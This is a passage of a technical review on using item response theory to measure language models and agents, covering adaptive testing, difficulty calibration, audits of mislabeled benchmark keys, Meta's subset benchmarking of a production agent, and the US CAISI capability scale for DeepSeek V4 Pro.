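Suppose a checkpoint has a 99% chance of passing each question in four fifths of a benchmark and a 30% chance on the rest. If its ability rises by 0.3 logits under the Rasch model, these chances become 99.3% and 37%, and overall accuracy rises by only 1.5 points. With 500 questions per checkpoint, that is about 1.1 standard errors, which is easy to miss. If all 500 questions were as hard as that last fifth, the gain would be 6.7 points, or about 2.2 standard errors. A flat accuracy curve near a benchmark's maximum score is therefore weak evidence that training has stopped helping.

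But estimated ability can rise smoothly even while a model gets worse at a task. Hofmann and colleagues first tried a single scale for all six benchmarks. Amber-6.7B gets worse during pretraining on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, yet its estimated ability went up. The fitted statistical model had given most weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend, so the researchers fitted a separate scale to each benchmark. A separate scale could still hide a policy's decline on a few topics within that benchmark.

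In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models, and their results also support the ability scale. Model rankings on GSM8K and on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions had a correlation of 0.74 when based on ability and 0.50 when based on accuracy. The scale can also separate models with the same accuracy. Two models that each scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on the harder questions and the second on the easier ones. A Rasch scale would have given them equal abilities, since it uses only the number of passes.

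### Predicting difficulty from a question's wording

Calibration takes a lot of work because every new question needs answers from many models. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid most of this work. They start from the same problem as the checkpoint example. Two hospitals, for instance, can't compare average scores if each has tested a model on its own private data.

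They fitted Rasch models to the results of 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets in HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks. Adding discriminations or guessing rates did not improve predictions, probably because there were too few language models to estimate them well. They then scored randomly chosen language models on 50 questions and predicted whether they would answer 50 others correctly. Predictions from Rasch ability and question difficulty had an AUC (the chance that a correct answer had received a higher forecast than a wrong one) of 0.78. Predictions from the average score had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

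This comparison is less impressive than it looks. A model's average score gives the same forecast for every question, so it can't predict which questions the model will pass, however well it measures the model's ability. The gap shows that knowing the difficulties helps with prediction, but not that it improves the measurement of ability.

A second experiment is more relevant to comparing policies. For each dataset, Truong and colleagues left one model out of the calibration and scored it on 50 easy subsets and 50 hard subsets, each with 100 questions. The Rasch estimates clustered around the model's ability on the whole dataset, while the average scores, converted to log-odds, were often far from it. This is the correction needed in the example with two prompt mixes, applied to real models.

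Correcting for difficulty changes very little when all models answer the same questions. In a web summary of the work, Truong, Tu and colleagues report that ability and average score had a correlation of 0.99 on one dataset and ranked the models identically. They have also added adaptive testing to HELM, and users can download the question difficulties.

To reduce the work of calibrating new questions, Truong and colleagues used the language model Llama-3-8B to turn each question's text into a list of 4,096 numbers, then trained a linear formula to predict difficulty from them. They call this *amortized calibration* because the work of training the formula is spread over all later questions. The predicted difficulties fitted the tested models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated from those answers, including on questions held out of training.

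That is much better than Krsteski and Meyer's result for AI agents. Exam-style questions may be easier to judge from their wording. Each text also began with a description of its dataset, so the formula that covers all 22 datasets may succeed partly by distinguishing between datasets.

They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. On the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, they estimated the abilities of eight held-out models separately from the original and generated questions, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.81. This is encouraging, but with only eight models it isn't strong evidence that generated questions can replace the originals.

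In simulations, adaptive testing needed on average 53% fewer questions than random testing to reach the same reliability, and up to 86% fewer. The simulated test-takers followed the Rasch model exactly, so the reduction could be smaller for real ones.

Truong and colleagues used the scale to score the safety of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench. The scores were 0.79 for the March 2023 version, 0.99 for June 2023, 0.02 for November 2023 and −0.63 for version 0125. The researchers date version 0125 to January 2023 and describe a rise followed by a drop. But OpenAI released it in January 2024, so the score fell in each of the last two versions.

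### Ability as a function of training compute

Developers often have to decide how to train a large model before they can afford to train it. They train small models, fit a curve of performance against computing power (a *scaling law*), and extend the curve. The usual curve describes one benchmark and says nothing about another with harder questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, instead fit the curve to ability:

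θ = α × log(training compute) + β

predicted score = average over questions of 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The constants α and β describe how the model improves, and a and b describe the questions. The first line therefore stays the same when the developer switches to different questions that test the same skill.

They tested the method on 6,612 checkpoints from models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text. The task was to predict which of two mixtures would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. They calibrated 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks on five of the mixtures, then measured each checkpoint from the other 20 with only 50 questions per benchmark. They recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which contains more information than a pass or failure. In simulations with very little noise, these probabilities were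 enough to calibrate Rasch difficulties from as few as two models, which would help where only a small panel is available.

The results depended on the benchmark:

| Benchmarks | Result compared with ordinary scaling laws |
|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, ARC Easy, MMLU | As good as the best ordinary method |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Better |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No usable trend |

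Truong and colleagues attribute the three failures to questions that are too much alike. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge. HellaSwag also failed, although it gave Hofmann and colleagues one of their clearest training curves. The models here were much smaller and came from a single project, so a benchmark that works well for one group of models may not work for another.

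Fluid Benchmarking also estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easier half of a benchmark and used it to predict results on the harder half. The predicted curves were close to the real ones, and predictions of ARC Challenge results from ability on ARC Easy were also close. This is good evidence that developers whose benchmark has become too easy can put results on the old questions and new, harder ones on the same scale. To do this, they need difficulty estimates for the harder questions, already calculated from earlier models' results, and those difficulties may change if the testing conditions do.

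### Item parameters that come from other models

All these methods assume that a question is as difficult for the new policy as it was for the calibration panel. Hofmann and colleagues' results partly support this assumption, because their six test models were not in the panel, but the panel consisted of similar pretrained models. A policy that is better than every panel model is harder to measure. Questions that no panel model passed all get the same maximum difficulty, even if some are harder than others, and an adaptive test quickly moves a strong policy on to these questions. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating regularly with new models.

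Li and colleagues checked the assumption on ARC by leaving some models out of the calibration. In one experiment, they left out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, whose architecture differs from most others'. In another, they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and evaluated 322 later ones. They compared the ability estimated from a short adaptive test with the ability estimated from all the questions, and the accuracy predicted from the short test with the actual accuracy.

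| Models tested | Average error in ability | Average error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.084 | 3.2 points |
| Unseen family | 0.091 | 4.4 points |
| Later releases | 0.126 | 4.4 points |

The ability errors are small, but both ability estimates rely on the panel's item parameters. If many questions had become easier for newer models, both estimates would be too high and the error could still be small. The accuracy column is a more independent check, and its error grew by about a third. An error of that size is tolerable for ranking models that differ widely, but two successive checkpoints may differ by less than 4 points.

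Later models are not always better, so this was a fairly easy test. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a harder one, with calibration models from the bottom 50% or 70% of a leaderboard and test models from the top 30%. Each method used a tenth of the questions. An item response method called gp-IRT did worse than the plain average of a random sample, both at estimating scores and at ranking models, and so did most of the other elaborate methods. Only AIPW, which combines predictions with a random sample that corrects their errors, still performed well. gp-IRT is not adaptive, so the result doesn't apply directly to Fluid Benchmarking, but it is a serious reason for caution when testing a policy that is stronger than the calibration models. An easy precaution is to add some randomly chosen questions and check that the policy's results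 on them match the forecasts.

Discrimination seems to transfer less well than difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected questions using item parameters from one language and tested the selection in another. On MMLU, the rank correlation was 0.88 with Rasch parameters, 0.78 with 2PL and 0.73 when a guessing parameter was added. On MGSM, a set of translated arithmetic problems, all three versions reached about 0.95. An adaptive test based on 2PL weights information by the square of discrimination, so it relies heavily on the less stable parameter. For a policy unlike the panel, choosing questions by difficulty alone may be safer.

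### What low-discrimination questions turned out to be

If a question's answer key is wrong, better models fail it more often, because they give the right answer. The 2PL model in Fluid Benchmarking allows only positive discriminations, so such a question gets a discrimination close to zero and the program almost never asks it. Hofmann and colleagues checked this on a version of MMLU in which annotators had marked errors. A random test of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, while an adaptive test contained 0.01.

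In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the same pattern to search for errors in seven benchmarks, using 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions. They fitted two curves to each question. In one, a model's chance of agreeing with the answer key approaches 100% as its ability rises, and in the other it approaches zero. If the second curve fits better, stronger models tend to disagree with the key, so the question is suspect.

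| Ranking method | Wrong keys among the top 100 | Among the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two curves | 98% | 95% |
| Lowest 2PL discrimination | 95% | 72.5% |

Low discrimination alone therefore finds the clearest errors but soon starts flagging sound questions too. The two-curve test flagged 874 questions, of which 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Another language model, GPT-5.4, made these judgments because checking some 20,000 questions by hand was impractical. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspect questions, but the judge and the panel could still make the same mistakes.

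Many errors came from mechanical rules for building benchmarks. One rule paired a short "correct" response with a much more detailed "wrong" one that contained a planted mistake, but the detail missing from the short response sometimes mattered more than the mistake. Other errors had carried over from older benchmarks into newer ones. In one case, the preferred answer about business etiquette in Japan claimed that women are expected to lead meetings.

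A suspicious pattern doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. The test also flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, whose keys experts had written and checked. On these, weak models seemed to guess at random while strong ones agreed on a plausible wrong answer. From the results alone, this looks the same as an error in the key, so Land and Bikel treat the flagged questions as a list for people to review.

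Wrong keys can also make a model look better than it is. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a highly ranked reward model, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because its training data are not public. Either way, some of its score comes from matching the benchmarks' mistakes. Developers should therefore check whether a new checkpoint's gain on a benchmark is concentrated on questions with suspect keys.

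## A production agent at Meta tested 574 times

A company that tests one product repeatedly can calibrate its questions on that product's own earlier results, without a panel of other models. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) applies this approach to an AI agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. Developers keep changing the agent's models, prompts and tools, and check its performance on a 519-question benchmark that takes about three hours to run. An automated grader marks each answer pass or fail.

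She and Lin wanted to know how well a run on part of the benchmark could estimate the full result when the questions differ in difficulty. They took 574 past runs from a 52-day period, used the 287 runs from the first 28 days for calibration and tested the methods on the 287 later ones. Each run had valid results for at least 80% of the questions, so they could calculate the result a shorter test would have given and compare it with that run's full pass rate.

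### Four ways to ask fewer questions

**Random sampling** draws a set number of questions and reports the pass rate on them.

Caching reuses old results. If nearly all runs in the past seven days passed a question, the program counts it as a pass without asking it again, and if nearly all failed, it counts it as a failure. With a tolerance of 5%, meaning that at most 5% of recent results went against the majority, the agent still had to answer the remaining 62% of the questions.

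**A fixed subset** uses the same questions in every run. She and Lin fitted a Rasch model to the calibration runs, sorted the questions by difficulty and divided the list into equal *strata*, one for each question they wanted to keep. They kept the question closest to the median difficulty in each stratum. With 200 strata, each kept question represents a stratum of two or three.

**Adaptive testing** picks each question based on the run's answers so far, as in Fluid Benchmarking. She and Lin tried it with a Rasch model, which gives each run one ability, and with a multidimensional 2PL model, which gives each run several.

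### Reconstructing the full score

The pass rate on a fixed subset can serve directly as an estimate of the full score, with each question weighted by the size of its stratum. This doesn't work for adaptive testing, which deliberately selects questions that the agent has about an even chance of passing. The program therefore estimates the agent's ability from the answers and uses it to predict the missing results:

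estimated score = (passes observed + sum of predicted chances on unasked questions) / 519

Suppose the agent passes 110 of 200 adaptively chosen questions, or 55%. If its predicted chances of passing the other 319 questions add up to 255 expected passes, its estimated full score is 365/519, or 70%.

For fixed subsets, She and Lin also tried gp-IRT, the method that did badly elsewhere when the tested models were stronger than the calibration models. It averages the direct estimate and the reconstruction, giving the direct estimate a weight of

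λ = b² / (v + b²),

where b is the reconstruction's typical error on past runs and v is the sampling variance of the direct estimate. If v is 0.0002 and b is one percentage point, the direct estimate gets a third of the weight. If b is two points, it gets two thirds. With difficulty strata the averaging hardly mattered, since it lowered the error at 200 questions only from 1.43 to 1.40 points.

### Errors and rankings

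The table gives the estimates' average distance from the full pass rate, in percentage points, and the rank correlation between the estimated and full scores of the 287 test runs. The fixed subset uses gp-IRT. Caching has no set number of questions, so its row shows the settings that came closest, which averaged 105, 201 and 299 questions.

| Method | Error, 100 questions | 200 | 300 | Rank correlation, 100 questions | 200 | 300 |
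|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.975 |
| Caching | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 | 0.904 | 0.963 | 0.984 |
| Fixed subset | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 | 0.923 | 0.972 | 0.986 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.954 | 0.982 | 0.992 |

Adaptive testing with several abilities was the most accurate at every size. The fixed subset's lead over random sampling at 100 questions may be luck. When She and Lin rebuilt the subset from ten stretches of the calibration period, its error at that size ranged from 2.04 to 2.97 points. At 200 questions, the error ranged from 1.35 to 1.59 points, so every version beat random sampling. One day of calibration (14 runs) worked about as well as four weeks.

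Caching had by far the largest errors but ranked the runs about as well as the other methods. This is likely because it rounds pass rates. If a question passes 80% of the time, caching counts it as always passing, and a hundred such questions would add almost 4 points to a typical run's score. An error that is nearly the same in every run barely affects the ranking.

### Why difficulty strata beat clustering

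She and Lin also tried two more elaborate ways to choose a fixed subset. One grouped questions with similar records of passes and failures, and the other grouped questions with similar 2PL parameters. Each took the most central question from every cluster and weighted it by the cluster's size. The errors with gp-IRT were:

| Selection | 50 questions | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty strata | 3.28 | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
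| Clusters of similar records | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.12 | 1.27 |
| Clusters of similar parameters | 5.47 | 2.88 | 2.07 | 1.50 |
| Random (plain pass rate) | 4.41 | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |

Clustering by past records was best for small subsets, but with 200 or more questions, both kinds of clustering did worse than random sampling. She and Lin suggest that versions of one agent produce too few distinct patterns of results to estimate several parameters per question reliably, while stratifying requires only ranking the questions by difficulty. They point out that random sampling is harder to beat when the subset is a large share of the benchmark.

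Unreliable parameters can't be the whole explanation, because adaptive testing did best with a model of the same kind. Unequal weights probably contributed. If one question represents a cluster of ten, an unexpected failure on it lowers the estimated score by almost 2 points. In a subset with 200 equal strata, an unexpected failure lowers the score by half a point. Adaptive testing avoids this because it counts each observed answer once and predicts the answers to all the remaining questions.

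Other studies give simple selection only partial support. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped coding tasks by how many earlier runs had solved them and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. This cut the median error by 31% to 51% compared with random sampling. Splitting the groups further by software project usually made the estimates worse, because the groups became too small. The best method was more elaborate and chose the tasks in each group on which the agent's recorded actions had been closest to the group's average, instead of drawing at random. This lowered the average error by a further 3% to 11% for subsets of 5% or 10% of the benchmark.

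*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods calibrated on older models and tested on newer ones. Random sampling had an average error of 2.01 points, and the established methods that learn from past results had errors of at least 2.15. The paper's own method had the lowest error, 1.73. It draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one where a few reference models score closest to their averages on a larger pool.

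### Why the team deployed the fixed subset

Meta's evaluation system runs many questions in parallel, while adaptive testing must wait for each answer before choosing the next question. If each question took five minutes, 200 questions in sequence would take almost 17 hours, far longer than the full benchmark takes now. Adaptive testing also needs software that tracks each run and updates its ability estimate.

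With a fixed subset, developers know in advance what a run will involve and can see which questions went from pass to fail between versions. The team deployed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Fixed subsets are moderately less accurate than adaptive selection, with 300 fixed questions giving about the same error as 200 chosen adaptively using estimates of several abilities.

### Deciding whether an update helped

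She and Lin did not measure how often a shorter test would lead to the wrong decision about an update. The following rough calculation is not from their paper. If two runs have independent errors averaging about 1 percentage point each, the average error in their difference is about √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.8 points. Two versions with equal full scores would then seem to differ by more than 3.5 points in about one comparison out of 20.

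A shared fixed subset lets part of the error cancel. If its questions happen to be too easy for both versions, both scores are too high and the difference is less affected. When each score has a typical error e and the two errors have a correlation ρ, the difference has a typical error of

e × √(2(1 − ρ)).

The fixed subset has an error of 1.4 points at 200 questions. If its errors for two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the error in the difference between their scores is also 1.4 points. The fixed subset would then be as good for comparing two versions as an adaptive test with independent errors of 1 point. Ling and colleagues found that such correlations are generally positive, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. But She and Lin don't report the correlation for their agent, and adaptive tests of two similar versions would also share many questions, so some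 of their errors would cancel.

All these errors are measured against the same run's score on the whole benchmark, which itself varies between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), each coding agent had ten full runs on 500 tasks, and the gap between its lowest and highest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. If the scores of Meta's agent had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between identical full runs, the difference between two full runs would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Testing each version on 200 questions, with independent errors of 1 point, would raise that to about 2.8. With one run per version, a 2-point improvement would be hard to detect using either the full benchmark or 200 questions.

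Repeated runs on shared questions can reduce this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the smallest statistically significant difference between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The threshold was 11 points when the analysis ignored that both models had answered the same questions, and 8 points when it compared them question by question. Also averaging repeated answers to each question lowered it to 2 to 4 points.

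### Transfer to five other agents

She and Lin then applied the fixed subset, without recalibrating it, to 299 runs of five other families of agents with different frameworks, tools and model configurations. At 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling and 1.40 on the original agent. Across all the subset sizes they tried, gp-IRT had a lower error than random sampling at 11 of 12. The results at 200 questions varied between families:

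| Family | Runs | Error, random | Error, fixed subset | Rank correlation, random | Rank correlation, fixed subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 1.97 | 1.67 | 0.622 | 0.506 |
| B | 146 | 1.81 | 1.46 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| C | 56 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 0.881 | 0.928 |
| D | 34 | 2.05 | 1.67 | 0.940 | 0.977 |
| E | 12 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 0.894 | 0.881 |

She and Lin conclude that the Rasch model captured something about question difficulty that holds across agents. The lower errors in four of the five families support this, at least for agents tested on the same benchmark at the same company.

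The fixed subset had the same error in families A and D, 1.67 points, but the rank correlation was only 0.506 in A, compared with 0.977 in D. The runs in A probably had such similar full scores that an error of this size was enough to change their order. Successive updates to one agent may also have similar scores, so a high rank correlation over hundreds of varied runs is weak evidence that a subset can put two neighboring versions in the right order.

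A large jump in ability would be a harder test. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that when the new models are better than all the old ones, most methods of estimating full scores stop beating a simple average over a random sample. After any major change to the agent's models, prompts, tools or execution system, She and Lin recommend recalibrating.

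### Regressions hidden by reused results

Caching is risky because it can hide failures that an update introduces. With a tolerance of 5%, the program reuses results for about 195 of the 519 questions. If an update makes the agent fail 26 questions stored as passes, the true score drops by 5 points but the reported score doesn't change. A fixed subset of 200 would contain about ten of those 26 on average, so its score would also drop by about 5 points.

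She and Lin's results may understate this risk. They describe the agent as fairly mature, with limited day-to-day change, so few updates may have broken questions it had reliably passed. Their cache also drew on recent runs that covered most or all of the benchmark. A team that relied on caching would stop collecting new results for the stored questions unless it regularly ran them anyway.

A cache can avoid hiding regressions if it reuses a grade only when the answer is identical. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* describes a cache that stores the judge's score with the exact output it graded. The cache saves only calls to the judge, because the model still has to answer every question, and it helps less with agents whose answers vary from run to run.

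Keeping only questions of medium difficulty carries a similar risk to caching. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests a rule that keeps tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. These tasks are informative for ranking agents, but the rule leaves out easy tasks, where a newly broken tool might show up most clearly. Stratifying by difficulty keeps some questions from the whole range.

Nobody has measured how many regressions Meta's fixed subsets would miss or how many false alarms they would raise, and She and Lin list this as future work. They advise developers to run the full benchmark periodically and compare its score with the subset's estimate. A full run can also reveal failures confined to the 319 questions that a 200-question subset leaves out.

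## The US government's capability scale for DeepSeek V4 Pro

Meta compared versions of one agent on one benchmark, but a government measuring how far one country's AI models trail another's has to compare models from many developers, released years apart and tested on different benchmarks. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this work. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. On May 1, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 trailed the leading American models by about eight months. DeepSeek's own results put the gap at about two months.

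### How CAISI built the scale

CAISI went from test results to months in four steps:

1. It tested models under common conditions. In agent tasks, which require a model to use tools over many turns, every model ran in the same simple agent program with the same token budget.
2. It fitted a Rasch model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. The five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) had equal weight, as did the benchmarks within each domain.
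3. It converted the abilities into points, which it calls "IRT-estimated Elo" after the rating system used in chess.
4. It plotted the scores against release dates and drew separate trend lines through the frontier models of the United States and China.

V4 was tested on nine of the 16 benchmarks. Older benchmarks help to place older models on the scale, and models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two sets. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report that uses the same method, lists six of the older benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the hacking test Cybench.

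CAISI says it chose the Rasch model over more complex ones for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance". It also says it controlled budgets and agent programs to make results comparable.

### What a gap of 460 points means

GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. CAISI says that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so the gap of 460 points corresponds to an odds ratio of

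3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

This is about 2.5 logits. If V4 has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 58% chance. If V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should have 93%, and if V4 has 90%, GPT-5.5 should have 99%.

The July report describes the scale slightly differently, using the usual Elo convention that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Under that definition, 200 points multiply the odds by 3.16, so "triple" is probably rounded, and 460 points multiply them by about 14.

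Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it about three times V4's odds of solving each task. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 749. The 95% confidence intervals are ±28 points for V4 and ±46 for GPT-5.4 mini. If the errors are independent, V4 leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 ± 54 points, so their order is uncertain.

CAISI reports these results on the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
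|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
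| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |

No row except OTIS-AIME-2025 seems to show an odds ratio as large as 12.5. GPT-5.5 solved all 30 problems on that benchmark, so the ratio is infinite. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, scores of 71% and 32% give a ratio of 5.2. The ratios are smaller partly because each benchmark averages over easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 passes half of a benchmark's tasks 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 12.5 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would pass 99.6% of the first half and 40% of the second, or 70% overall, and the ratio between the overall odds would be only 2.3.

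Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The ratio is 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 1.3 on FrontierScience, and difficulties would have to vary enormously for a true ratio of 12.5 to look that small. V4's deficit therefore seems to vary between kinds of task, which a single Rasch ability can't represent.

### A hacking score from part of a benchmark

V4 attempted only some of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, so CAISI used its item response model to estimate V4's score on the full set. She and Lin's reconstruction of full scores for Meta's agent shows how this can work.

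Suppose V4 had attempted 100 challenges and passed 40, and its predicted chances of passing the other 185 added up to 51. Its estimated score would be (40 + 51)/285, or 32%. Its 40% pass rate on the attempted challenges would be too high an estimate because those challenges were easier than the rest.

The estimate for the missing challenges is based on V4's overall ability, so if V4 is worse at hacking than that ability suggests, the estimate is too high and V4's true score is below 32%. The filled-in results may not have affected the 800 points, because a Rasch fit can leave out tasks that a model never attempted. But V4 has fewer real results in the cyber domain, so luck has more effect on its score there.

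### Three benchmarks produce most of the gap

DeepSeek's technical report compares V4 with American models on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected. CAISI interprets those results as showing that V4 is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out about two months before V4. CAISI's own results put V4 level with GPT-5, which came out about eight months before V4.

*Latest open artifacts (#21)*, by Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert (2026) in their open-models newsletter Interconnects, traces the large gap to V4's low scores on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The published percentages support this explanation. On these three benchmarks V4 averages 41%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. On the other six it averages 88%, compared with 87% for Opus 4.6 and 92% for GPT-5.5. Those six scores alone would support DeepSeek's view that V4 is about level with Opus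 4.6.

Domain weighting increases the influence of CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. The first two are each the only benchmark V4 took in their domain, while three mathematics benchmarks share one domain. If the weights apply to the nine benchmarks alone, the first two get 20% each and PortBench gets 10%. Together they have half the weight, instead of the third they would have if all nine counted equally.

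The three disputed benchmarks probably have an even greater influence on V4's estimated ability. V4 passes about 96% of the mathematics problems, so those problems provide little information about its ability. CAISI did not publish each benchmark's share of the information, but a rough calculation from the average pass rates puts mathematics at about 4%, despite its 20% weight, and the three disputed benchmarks at about two thirds.

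The weighting is defensible because nearly solved benchmarks can't separate strong models, but it makes the overall score depend heavily on which hard tasks the evaluator includes. Lambert (2026) had already argued in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap between open and closed models hides which capabilities they have.

CAISI says it committed to its whole benchmark suite before seeing the results. This rules out one way of exaggerating the gap, though the choice of suite can still affect the gap's size. CAISI's chart comparing its results with DeepSeek's is less neutral than the 800-point score, because the CAISI half shows only benchmarks on which V4 lags.

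### Difficulty, held-out tasks or contamination

Unequal difficulty can't explain much of the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6, since all three were tested on the same nine benchmarks. The difficulty estimates matter more for the incomplete hacking test and for comparisons with older models. The government's disagreement with DeepSeek is mainly about which tasks should count.

One possible reason for V4's uneven results is *contamination*, in which test questions or close copies of them enter a model's training data. V4 did poorly on two benchmarks that CAISI describes as held out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, CAISI's own private test, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another language. The other is the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which are not public but may have reached a few outside parties.

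*How far behind are open models?*, a web analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern. For each score threshold on a benchmark, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach that score. It puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. It attributes the smaller gap on public benchmarks to open developers filtering test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, tuning their models to public tests, or both.

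The same analysis gives reasons the private figure may be too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can degrade results. Closed models may also have seen some private questions, since testers send the questions through the developers' own services. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 on cloud servers it set up itself, and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond.

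In CAISI's figures, V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini's score dropped by almost the same amount, from 73% to 41%. If contamination from leaked questions explains V4's public score, GPT-5.4 mini must have benefited about as much. It seems more likely that PortBench is a harder test that separates strong models better. From V4 to GPT-5.5, the log-odds of the average score rise by 1.5 on PortBench but only by 0.4 on SWE-Bench Verified.

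V4 also trailed on the hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as public. This is further evidence against contamination as the only explanation. Contamination may still have raised some public scores, but the held-out benchmarks are also among the hardest for V4, so these results can't separate the effect of holding a benchmark out from the effect of its difficulty.

Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, which does not average over tasks as CAISI does. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* lists official scores of about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, against CAISI's 63% and 79%. Both models score about 6 points lower in CAISI's figures, so the gap between them hardly changes. CAISI used the same scoring method for every model, and there is little reason to think it put V4 at a particular disadvantage.

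### One agent program for every model

Brand and Lambert object more broadly to testing every model in the same basic setup. For programming tasks, the models got a command line, a simple loop and a fixed number of tokens, but developers train their models to work in fuller agent programs such as Claude Code or OpenCode. Brand and Lambert want evaluators to give each model the program and prompts that suit it. They point out that benchmarks run in the basic setup can suggest that models can't port applications to a new language, even though developers had used AI to port Bun, a large JavaScript tool, from Zig to Rust.

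Using the same program for every model keeps the conditions equal, but a task's difficulty depends partly on those conditions. If one model has trained with a similar program and another has not, the task can show DIF between them even if both receive identical instructions. Letting each developer pick a program would create a different problem, because the evaluation would then compare combinations of model and program.

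Token budgets involve the same choice. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. It counted output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. A test with equal spending could therefore give a different result from one with equal tokens.

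The two critics disagree about the size of the gap between open and closed models. Brand, who wrote most of the passage on CAISI, thinks open models are closer to closed ones in real performance. Lambert also considers the benchmarks imperfect but thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does. They cite Epoch AI's capability index, another scale built with item response theory, on which the gap has mostly stayed between three and seven months since early 2025.

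### From points to months

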